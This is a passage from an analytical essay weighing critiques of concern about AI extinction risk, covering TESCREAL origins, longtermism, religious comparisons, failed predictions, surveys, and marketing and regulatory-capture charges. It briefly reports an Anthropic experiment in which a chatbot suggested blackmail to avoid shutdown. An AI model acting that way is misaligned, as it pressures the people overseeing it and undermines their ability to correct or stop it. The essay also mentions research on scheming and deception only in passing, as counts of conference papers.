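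Even complete proof of where concern about AI came from would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Judging a claim by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Galton also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in algorithms. A careful critic can still use origins to decide how much weight to give an opinion. If members of a community prize intelligence above everything else, they may be too quick to believe that a more intelligent machine would be all-powerful, so their opinion deserves less weight when they offer it without an argument. When they do give an argument, such as that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off, a critic has to find the mistake in it.

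### The people and money behind AGI

Gebru and Torres make a stronger case about how the first AGI companies began. Tallinn, of the Future of Life Institute, invested early in DeepMind. Musk and Altman started OpenAI with other wealthy backers, including Peter Thiel, and Musk has called a longtermist book a close match for his philosophy. Gebru adds that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. She had ignored these ideas for years because few people in her field took them seriously, and began writing about them when their supporters had become too powerful to avoid.

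Jaiswal writes that Gebru and Torres say current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. The list includes Dustin Moskovitz, whose money has paid for much of the research on AI safety, and Andreessen, who thinks worries about safety are mostly a hindrance. The total is less informative than it looks because it treats their contributions as funding for the same thing.

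Saying that the bundle "drives" the race is also a strong claim. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit and calls this part of the explanation. To show that the bundle drives the race today, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that companies would spend much less on AGI without it. Founders' beliefs can explain why a laboratory opened, but they explain less about why ordinary investors later paid for its data centres.

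### Hope and fear as one worldview

Torres told the Truthdig audience that doomers and accelerationists imagine much the same future of digital minds, immortality and space settlement, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everybody. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page that introduces the paper, repeats Torres's view that the two visions are "more or less identical".

Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share many assumptions but notes that they want opposite things. Yudkowsky would halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen blames people who delay it for deaths that AI could have prevented. Knowing that both men hope humanity's descendants will reach the stars does little to help a legislator who has to vote on a ban.

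Many people who warn about AI do not share that hope. Some signed the pause letter because they worried about misinformation or job losses, for instance. Gebru and Torres partly anticipate this objection. They accept that many people working on AGI may not realise how close they are to these communities, and say the ideologies drive the race even though not everyone in it subscribes to them. This answers the objection to their claim about the race, but it leaves the fourth premise weaker, because people can fear AGI without ever having wanted the utopia.

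Torres, for example, rejects the whole bundle and still reaches a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that advanced technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it.

The 2024 paper's practical advice does not depend on the four premises either. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system meant to do everything, because testers need to know what a product is for. This is an engineering argument, and Huxley's membership in the Eugenics Society has no bearing on it. Many people who fear superintelligence would accept the argument.

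### Caution without longtermism

Torres's main objection to longtermism is that it seems to permit terrible acts. Torres asks what would be "off the table" for protecting a future paradise for trillions of people. When asked how many people might die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky said that there should be enough survivors to form a viable reproductive population, because there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars.

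The basic case for caution does not depend on such an extreme view. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths. Someone who dislikes such calculations could still object that no company has the right to gamble with people's lives without their consent. Both arguments depend on the danger being real and fairly near, which is a question about AI rather than the value of future generations. Brennan makes the same point by comparing AI with climate change, arguing that which one people worry about more will depend on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years.

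Longtermism matters more in deciding how much to sacrifice. Someone who is nearly certain of extinction, as Yudkowsky is, might accept a serious risk of war to stop AGI even if they cared only about people now alive. If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 400 million, and a war that left only a small breeding population would kill many times more than that. Only the value of future generations could justify that many deaths. Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other aims since 1945. That is true, but few of them have included trillions of unborn people in the calculation.

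Brennan also claims that no significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI, because those who worry about it expect it soon. Gebru, however, remembers hearing an argument for acting on very small odds. More than ten years before the Truthdig conversation, an acquaintance who had been to an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made preventing it the most important task, because so many future people were at stake. Her memory is evidence that someone made this argument, but not of how common it was.

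AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, argues against longtermism without mentioning eugenics. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks, but they find three faults in the reasoning that longtermists build on these premises.

Müller and Spielkamp call the first fault technological determinism. They mean that people assume AGI is coming and discuss only how to align it, so the public never gets to decide whether to build it. This is a fair criticism of Altman, who announced in 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but a strange one to make of people who demand a ban, since a ban only makes sense if AGI is avoidable. Yet Müller and Spielkamp cite Yudkowsky's article calling for a complete shutdown as a pessimistic example of determinism.

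The next fault is false precision. The probability of a coin landing heads can be measured over many tosses, but a probability for human-level AI comes from asking experts what they think about something that has never happened. Multiplying such a guess by a nearly infinite number of future lives gives a result that looks scientific and outweighs everything else. Müller and Spielkamp add that longtermists may favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses, for example, could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but admit that researchers would have to test whether the bias exists. The objection to false precision applies equally to confidently low and confidently high estimates of the danger.

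The last fault is an illusion of neutrality. Preventing extinction seems to take no side because everyone wants to avoid it, but a calculation can include only what someone has turned into a number. Dignity and justice are hard to quantify, so they tend to be left out, although many moral theories hold that benefits elsewhere can never outweigh a violation of basic rights. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that people working on present harms cannot have a real dialogue with strict longtermists, whose method will always override them. Brennan, however, reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to effective altruism, divided its money between helping people now and protecting future generations. The conflict is real in theory, but people who accept longtermism do not always act on it in full.

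### Whose harm safety papers mention

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro take up the eugenics claim and add measurements. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought made the white, middle-class man the model of the human being. They suspected that AI safety protects this figure and treats harm to Black people as less important. They stated in advance which results would contradict this suspicion, then used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

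They found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers and overtook ethics in 2025. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them in passing, and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent mentioned any harm AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because the classifier normally counted work on social bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also checked which words researchers used for racial harm, whatever the paper's category. Researchers described the harm in the vocabulary of safety in three of the 254 papers focused on race. The most telling cases concern methods for making language models less toxic or better aligned, some of which work badly for speakers of African American English. Researchers presented even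 this problem as one of ethics.

Silva and Oduro attribute the omission to the field's eugenic roots, but their counts establish only the omission, not its cause. Specialisation could also explain it, because a paper about the inner workings of a neural network seldom mentions any group of people. The data also fit poorly with the idea that an apocalyptic ideology controls what safety researchers publish at conferences. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Researchers post much of their work on catastrophe elsewhere, so its true share of safety research is probably higher. Still, most of the 2,182 papers left out both extinction and race.

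### Facts, forecasts and values

If concern about AI is an ideology, one might expect people who have it to hold different values from their opponents. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests have included prominent supporters and critics of AI. The paper first appeared in December 2025. The counts below come from a revision dated September 2026, which covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

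Language models extracted each guest's claims about AI and broke them down into a conclusion and its premises. Each premise was a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models also added unstated premises that an argument needed to make sense. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different person, and found a real disagreement in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. Across the pairs, they identified 12,761 "root" disagreements, meaning those that did not simply follow from another disagreement.

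People talk about some kinds of premise more than others, so the researchers compared each kind's share of the roots with its share of everything the two speakers said.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Speakers disagreed much less about present facts, and somewhat less about values, than the share of the conversation each took up would suggest. They mostly disagreed about how AI works and what will happen. These are also factual questions in a broad sense, and together with present facts they account for about 85 per cent of the roots of disagreement. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures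 to keep up and thinks well-behaved systems could contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks one failure could be final.

Two language models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. The method can also detect conflicts over values. In a smaller debate about AI companions and human relationships, value judgements made up a third of the disagreements. People often leave their values unspoken, but the models can reconstruct them, and did so for more than 40 per cent of the value premises in the analysis.

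These results are evidence against a simple version of the ideology charge, that people fear AI because they have unusual values. They are much weaker evidence against Gebru and Torres, who also say that doomers and accelerationists share a vision and differ on probabilities. If both groups belong to one bundle, an analyst should find few conflicts over values between them. A better test would compare Yudkowsky's arguments with those of Gebru or AlgorithmWatch, where a disagreement about rights and calculation is already visible. Truong and colleagues also studied the arguments people gave, without assuming the speakers were sincere. Someone can adopt a forecast because it suits their friends or employer and then defend it with ordinary claims about causes.

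### Accelerationism as an ideology

Critics describe accelerationism as an ideology on much the same grounds. For a while Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, and Gebru suggested that the acronym might need extra letters for the accelerationists. Torres calls their wish to build powerful technology with little or no regulation the other "dark side" of the TESCREAL bundle. Müller and Spielkamp think accelerationists share longtermism's focus on the future but present it more cheerfully. They cite Hassabis, who told the *Guardian* that AI's contribution to solving climate change will far outweigh its energy use. Anyone who accepts that promise has a reason to excuse the energy use now, just as a longtermist may excuse a present harm for the sake of later generations.

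Accelerationism fits the definition of an ideology at least as well as concern about AI does. Its beliefs support one another, since faith in rapid progress makes regulation look deadly, and they serve investors who would profit from fewer rules. Andreessen's estimate of zero is also hard to explain by evidence alone, because no record of a new technology could completely rule out disaster. His argument that delay would lead to deaths still needs an answer on its merits. If AI would soon cure common diseases, a long pause would result in deaths that faster development could have prevented, whether or not the people who say so own shares in AI companies.

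## Comparisons with religion and with earlier predictions of disaster

Andreessen has also compared people who warn about AI to a religious sect. In a June 2023 essay, he called their views extreme and unscientific and said that some of them belonged to "apocalypse cults" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Other critics point out that many predicted technological disasters never happened. These critics judge the fear of AI by what it resembles, as advocates do when they compare AI to nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

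### What looks religious about the fear of AI

*Apocalypse of the Gaps* (Wood, 2024), an essay on the technology site HackerNoon, gives a popular version of the comparison with religion. Wood says the believers have prophets (Yudkowsky and Bostrom), scriptures (LessWrong and the theory of superintelligence) and heretics (people who ask for concrete evidence). He thinks the belief fills a "god-sized gap" in AI researchers by giving them a world to save. Other critics add an end time, the arrival of superintelligence, which brings salvation or ruin. They can also point to the habits of effective altruists, many of whom pledge part of their income, follow special diets and meet in small groups to discuss the same texts.

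Much of this also describes AI enthusiasts. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a techno-utopian dream in which technology repairs a broken world, extends the life of the body and finally frees the mind from it. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, finds deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the tech world's fixation on AI as a whole. Andreessen himself has written a manifesto in which many sentences begin "we believe". *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026), an essay on The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and public life, reads the manifesto as a creed and finds a prophetic tone in the announcements of a coming age of intelligence.

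### How well millenarianism fits

Scholars of religion call movements that expect the world to be transformed "millenarian", a more exact term than "cult". In *Millenarianism*, Svenungsson defines millenarianism narrowly as the belief, based on the Book of Revelation, that the saints will rule for a thousand years before the last judgement, and broadly as any expectation that life on earth will soon become radically better. Svenungsson warns that scholars use the word in different ways, so an exact definition is partly a matter of choice.

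The best-known criteria for a millenarian movement are the historian Norman Cohn's, which *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*, in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, reproduces. Such a movement expects a salvation that the faithful will enjoy as a group, that will come to this earth soon and suddenly, and that will make life perfect rather than merely better. People who expect AI to abolish disease and death within a few years meet most of these criteria, although they usually expect everyone to benefit, not only believers.

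Fear of extinction fits the comparison with religion much less well, because it includes no salvation. If AI kills everyone, the people who warned about it die too. Moynihan, a historian of ideas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has written a book on how people came to think about human extinction. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he argues that a religious apocalypse finally fulfills the moral order of the universe, whereas after an extinction the universe continues with nobody left to find anything good or bad.

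The comparison fits better if a critic uses a broader definition of millenarianism. Crockford's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021) includes in the term both the belief that technology will bring a golden age and the belief that it will destroy humanity. Another entry in the same dictionary, CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), describes a type that Catherine Wessinger calls "avertive", whose followers think people can escape the great catastrophe if they respond in the right way. This comes closest to what AI risk advocates believe. In Wessinger's account, the right response can also bring collective salvation. Yudkowsky's hope of reaching the stars resembles that promise, but a campaign for a six-month pause offers nothing similar. Without the promise, the description would apply to anyone who campaigns against a disaster,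 including supporters of arms control.

The movement concerned with advanced AI shares some social features with millenarian movements. CenSAMM lists traits that the scholar Dale Allison found in millenarian movements across cultures, including a charismatic leader, strong loyalty, a fresh revelation and ways of explaining disappointed expectations. Some of McLean's interviewees complained of insularity and deference to leaders, which fits the first two. Allison's list also includes breaking taboos and an interest in equality, which are less typical of alignment researchers. Scholars have also found millenarian traits in communism and Nazism, and CenSAMM notes that liberal writers have used the language of millenarianism to discredit rivals on the left and right as fanatics.

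### What a religious likeness would prove

Even if concern about advanced AI resembled religion in every respect, that would not show that the fear is mistaken, for the same reason that descending from eugenics would not. Andreessen accepts the general point, writing in an essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z, that questioning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. Truong and colleagues found that those arguments are mostly about causes and forecasts, which studying religious history cannot settle.

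If stories about the end of the world attract some people whatever the evidence, the likeness to religion could still be a reason to give believers' testimony less weight, as a community's origins can be. A critic making this argument would have to show that this attraction, rather than the progress of the software, explains why someone like Hinton changed his mind. The same suspicion would apply to those who expect AI to bring paradise.

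Moynihan offers a more useful way to treat the likeness to religion, drawn from an argument between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian hope for the end times in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had formed the idea of progress for themselves, after the promised end repeatedly failed to arrive. They went wrong later, he argued, when they stretched the idea to answer questions that Christianity had taught them to ask, such as what history is for. On this view, a sound idea can carry a religious distortion, and the sensible response is to find and remove the distortion.

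Moynihan thinks existential risk is such an idea. He considers the danger from AI real, but he distrusts the hope that a well-aligned AI would give history a final, perfect state that somebody should then lock in forever. He also worries that cosmic stakes encourage rash decisions. He draws a parallel with late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who imagined an all-powerful God and distinguished what God could do from what God had chosen to do, much as researchers now distinguish what a superintelligence could do from what an aligned one would do. The theologians could derive God's powers from the definition of omnipotence, but nobody can derive a computer's powers that way, so a reader who is told that a superintelligence could do anything has reason to ask by what physical means.

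### The argument from failed predictions

The second comparison has a simple structure:

1. People have often predicted that technology would destroy civilisation.
2. Those predictions have all been wrong.
3. The fear of AI is another prediction of the same kind.
4. AI will therefore probably not destroy civilisation.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a magazine essay from April 2026, lists the main earlier predictions: that nuclear war would kill everyone, that pollution and exhausted resources would leave a wasteland, that overpopulation would cause mass starvation, and that global warming would make the planet uninhabitable. Civilisation is still here, and many people now fear AI. The essay is mainly about why such ideas spread, and it says explicitly that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate apart from the general pattern. This is fair, because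 a track record gives a starting estimate, which the details of a case can raise or lower.

The essay's history also suggests that people have not feared the end of the world at every new invention, although the first premise is often exaggerated to say they have. Palladium finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution. Benjamin Franklin, watching the first balloons, hoped that air power would convince kings of the folly of war. From the 1860s some intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice. Fear of a technological apocalypse first became popular after the First World War, when writers across the West began to fear that the next great war would destroy civilisation.

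There was considerable evidence for that fear, since machine guns and motor transport had just helped to kill millions of people. It also proved partly justified, because the Second World War killed far more people than the First. Some writers foresaw the bombing of cities, though they overestimated how decisive it would be. Statesmen acted on the fear by founding the League of Nations and limiting warships in the Washington Naval Treaty, but neither prevented the war. Civilisation survived, so the prediction failed, but anyone who had dismissed it as hysteria in 1930 would have been badly unprepared for the war being fought in 1940.

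### Which cases belong on the list

The argument depends on the third premise, because a list of failed predictions can always be made longer. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 gives the usual examples: television would stop people reading, coffee shops would destroy the social order, machines would put textile workers out of work, and, according to Socrates, books would ruin the memory. None of these is a prediction of extinction, and the one about textile workers came true for many of them, since power looms destroyed handloom weavers' livelihoods.

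Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was responding to someone who argued that AI would be safe because people had once wrongly feared coffee. He objects that such examples are selected. Anyone who looks for false alarms can find them, but they can also find warnings that came too late or were ignored, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol. To learn from these cases, one would need to know which kind of mistake is more common, and Alexander doubts that anyone has counted. He admits that people on his own side also select their examples. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it reveals very little about AI.

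A fairer list would include only predictions that a technology would end civilisation or kill everyone, made by a substantial share of the people who understood it best. This excludes trains, which Victorian doctors feared would drive passengers mad but nobody thought would end the world. It also excludes the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because physicists agreed that it was safe and only a few laymen expected it to swallow the earth in a black hole. AI is different because leading researchers disagree about the danger, with Hinton and Bengio warning of it and LeCun dismissing it. Nuclear war stays on the list, and perhaps overpopulation and the worst climate scenarios. But nuclear war is an odd example of a failed prediction, because the weapons still exist and most people who warned about them described what would happen if governments used them, without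 claiming that governments were bound to.

### Disasters that people prevented

Some predictions of disaster failed because people believed them and acted, so it would be wrong to count them as false alarms. In 1974, for example, two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists found a hole in the layer over Antarctica in the 1980s, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering.

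The year 2000 bug is a less clear case. Many programs stored the year as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Crockford notes that people feared social and economic chaos, but very few problems occurred. By then programmers had been repairing the software for years, and governments had coordinated the work through the United Nations. Yet countries that had spent much less, including Italy, also had little trouble, so some of the alarm was probably excessive.

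The failed predictions about overpopulation should make campaigners for a pause in AI development uncomfortable. In the late 1960s the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he wanted governments to limit births. The famines did not come, largely because plant breeders developed wheat and rice with much higher yields. An accelerationist could reasonably cite this as a case where more technology averted a disaster. But the breeders had also taken the problem seriously, and were already working on it when Ehrlich made his prediction.

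Advocates cannot explain every quiet year by saying that their warnings worked, because then no outcome would count against them. Scientists can measure the decline of the banned ozone-depleting gases in the air, and anyone could inspect the code that contained the year 2000 bug. Someone who says that caution has prevented an AI disaster should likewise be able to name the system, the dangerous behaviour and the measure that stopped it.

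### How much a clean record reassures

Extinction differs from other disasters in that nobody survives to record it. Suppose many worlds each develop ten dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 90 per cent of the worlds survive all ten. If the chance is 30 per cent, only about 3 per cent do. In either case, historians on every surviving world would find that all ten predictions of extinction had failed, and they could not tell from this record alone whether their world had been safe or extremely lucky.

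Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. In one reply, a man survives a firing squad. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, our survival may be some evidence that the risks were low. The problem also applies only to extinction. If new technologies often killed a tenth of humanity, survivors would have recorded it, and no such disasters are on record. The fact that nobody would be left to record an extinction therefore makes the clean record somewhat less reassuring, but it gives no reason to think that the danger from AI is high.

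Even without this problem, a run of failed predictions cannot make the estimated chance of disaster very low. Under a standard rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has failed to happen *n* times has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening next time. After ten failed predictions that is 1 in 12, and after 200 it is 1 in 202, or about half a per cent. The rule assumes that the cases are alike and that we know nothing else. A sceptic who has other reasons to think AI harmless can start from a much lower number, but the low estimate then rests mainly on those reasons rather than on the failed predictions.

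Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He starts with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals would fail in the cold. Managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that could end the species, Price suggests a crude upper limit of about 1 in 10 million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. By that standard, even a half a per cent chance of killing everyone would be very high. Because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed disaster, he thinks those who want to set the concern aside carry the heavier burden of proof.

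Price is a philosopher and co-founded the Cambridge centre where Moynihan works, so he is not a neutral party, but the principle is ordinary risk management. Critics usually object that it would forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price answers that we should consider who is giving the warning, and that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. His argument supports investigating the danger more clearly than it supports a ban. Taking a warning seriously does little harm, while stopping a useful technology can lead to deaths, and someone who stopped at every alarm would risk those deaths each time.

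### Climate change, from both sides

Some conservatives think warnings about AI repeat earlier predictions of disaster. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom* describes a pattern in which campaigners predict a catastrophe, demand sweeping government powers, and set a new deadline when the old one passes. The newsletter's best evidence is that some of the same people have warned about both climate change and AI. Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, signed the Statement on AI Risk. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose Doomsday Clock shows how close it thinks humanity is to destruction, now counts AI among the threats, along with climate change and nuclear war.

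The article also says that the alarm is unfalsifiable, because layoffs would prove the danger and their absence would prove only that it was late or that people had prevented it. This is a fair warning, and the ozone test above is one answer to it. But the article then cites labour-market data that it says contradict the alarm, and no data could contradict an unfalsifiable claim. The data show that AI had not yet caused widespread unemployment. This is weak evidence against Bernie Sanders's warning about the next ten years, which is the forecast the article attacks, and it is not evidence about extinction.

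The comparison also works only if the alarm about climate change was false. Some predictions with specific dates failed, including several that the Arctic Ocean would be free of summer ice by now. But average temperatures have risen about as much as the main scientific models projected. Anyone who treats climate change as a precedent should therefore distinguish researchers' central estimates from the most dramatic public claims, and do the same for AI.

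Advocates draw the opposite lesson from climate change. McKibben said that after the world had ignored the early warnings about warming, it would be smart to "actually think this one through". But a single neglected warning, like a single false alarm about coffee, proves little about AI. Climate scientists also have a physical theory of how carbon dioxide traps heat and more than a century of thermometer readings to test it against, whereas researchers who give a p(doom) are mostly reporting a judgement. The comparison may also put off people who distrust climate policy and would otherwise have listened.

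### Nuclear war, pandemics and the people who disagreed

The Statement on AI Risk says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside" risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics and nuclear weapons have already killed people, as in the influenza of 1918 and at Hiroshima in 1945, while extinction caused by AI has no precedent. "Alongside" could mean that AI is as dangerous as the other two, that it belongs in the same broad class, or only that governments should include it among their priorities.

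In an earlier American poll by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, 59 per cent agreed with the Statement and 26 per cent disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, the group ran a second survey, published in August 2023 as *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety). The group recruited 1,101 American adults online and asked each to explain their answer. It then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed under headings, some comments under more than one.

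| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | A respondent's words |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will keep control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
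| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

These are percentages of the people who disagreed, so the 23.4 per cent in the second row is not the share of all Americans who doubt that AI could cause extinction. Few respondents used the arguments that commentators favour. Hardly anyone mentioned science fiction, though one respondent did argue from failed predictions, recalling a school or college paper from 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

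Many comments in the largest category objected to the comparison itself. Several respondents thought it extreme or unfair to compare AI with nuclear war, and others named climate change, which the Statement leaves out, as the more urgent danger. Rethink Priorities gave no separate figure for the nuclear objection. Some of these respondents still saw AI as a problem, including one who called it "something worth considering the risks of but not to that extreme". They objected to how AI was ranked against other dangers, and might well support laws to make it safer.

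Respondents younger than the median age of 30 were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3 against 27.8 per cent). The researchers had not planned this comparison and wanted a larger sample to confirm it. They also warned that people may give reasons they thought of after forming their view, in which case answering those reasons would not change their minds. The sample was not weighted to represent the country, and the responses date from a few months after GPT-4's release, when one respondent dismissed the danger because Siri still could not reliably take down text messages.

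The survey cannot show whether naming nuclear war lost the Statement any support, because everyone read the same sentence. The comparison annoyed some readers, but it may have persuaded others that the signatories were talking about more than lost jobs. To find out, researchers would have to show similar groups the sentence with and without its last ten words, which make the comparison.

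## The charges of marketing, capture and distraction

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the companies that build it. Critics have argued that companies give these warnings because fear helps sell the product, or because it helps large firms obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. Critics also charge that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, which could be true even if every speaker were sincere.

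### Fear as a sales pitch

Brian Merchant made the marketing charge early, in *Afraid of AI?* (2023), a column in the Los Angeles Times. Altman had recently said that he was "a little bit scared" of the technology his company was selling. Merchant wondered why any chief executive would keep announcing such worries, and his answer amounts to this argument:

1. Talk of catastrophe makes an AI product seem extraordinarily powerful.
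2. A product that seems powerful attracts users, business customers and investors.
3. AI companies know this and encourage the talk for that reason.
4. The companies' warnings are therefore advertising, and nobody should take them as evidence of danger.

Merchant thought business customers mattered most, because OpenAI was unlikely to earn most of its income from individual subscriptions. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they feared that competitors would do it first. A manager who hears that AI will transform every industry may buy it for the same reason, whether or not it is useful. But this explains predictions of upheaval at work better than predictions of extinction, because extinction would also kill the competitors that the manager fears.

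In April 2023 Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applied an argument about social media to AI. The journalist Joseph Bernstein had pointed out that alarm about Facebook's power to swing elections supported its sales pitch to advertisers, who would want a machine that could persuade anybody. Techdirt thought that alarm about superintelligence would appeal to investors and future employees in the same way. It also accused campaigners of making a living from panic, and considered them less excusable than Altman because he had a product.

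The search for an audience can change a message. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the YouTube creator Drew Spartz described his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

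An October 2026 article in the British magazine Prospect makes a subtler charge. It argues that the industry has set the terms of debate for years by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose creations most people cannot understand, and that the engineers now seem to believe this themselves. It quotes Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In this account, journalists accept what industry insiders tell them, whether the prediction is paradise or extinction, and treat outside critics as token sceptics. This charge does not need the third premise, because it does not require anyone to be insincere, so evidence that Altman or Amodei means what he says does not answer it.

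The first premise has some experimental support. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people who had read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This does not show that the headlines made people want to buy AI products.

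The second premise is harder to support. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction. They find no evidence that the talk caused the growth, and think ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the fear. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so a critic could also question the motives behind this paper. Some critics make the broader claim that warnings sped up AI development. That would be a reason to regret the warnings, but not evidence that companies planned the effect.

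Swoboda and his colleagues also give a reason to doubt the third premise. Executives in tobacco and energy typically played down the risks of their products, so an AI company that advertised its own danger would be unusual. Merchant can reply that AI companies are unusual because they market their products as powerful. But OpenAI has not always acted as if it wanted to spread fear. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. And in 2016, when OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell, Altman told a story, which Techdirt repeats to mock him, about keeping guns, gold and gas masks for disasters that included an attack by AI.

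### Rules that only large firms can meet

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The Conversation applied the idea to AI in 2023, after Altman suggested at the White House that the government should license those it trusted to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran a smaller company, Stability AI, said that licences "are a kinda moat".

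The charge grew much louder in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman agreed with him. Vice President JD Vance suspected that the companies' appeals for regulation were a "Trojan Horse", as Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) reported. The Dossier newsletter accused Amodei of trying to create a cartel, in which compliance would cost too much for small competitors and the companies already in front would "pull the ladder up behind them". People on the left worry about this too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Put as an argument, the charge is:

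1. Licences, audits and outside evaluators are expensive.
2. Large firms can afford them and small ones often cannot, so such rules protect large firms from competition.
3. The largest AI firms ask for these rules and give catastrophic risk as the reason.
4. The rules would therefore serve the firms rather than the public, and the risk is probably a pretext.

The first half of this conclusion can be true even when the second half is false. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* supports the charge with the American meat inspection law of 1906. The big Chicago meatpackers had favoured federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them regain European markets. In 1906 they argued mainly over who would pay, and they won, so the Treasury kept paying for the inspectors while smaller competitors now had to meet federal requirements too. But the filthy conditions that Upton Sinclair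 described in *The Jungle* were real, and the newsletter itself calls the law a landmark in food safety.

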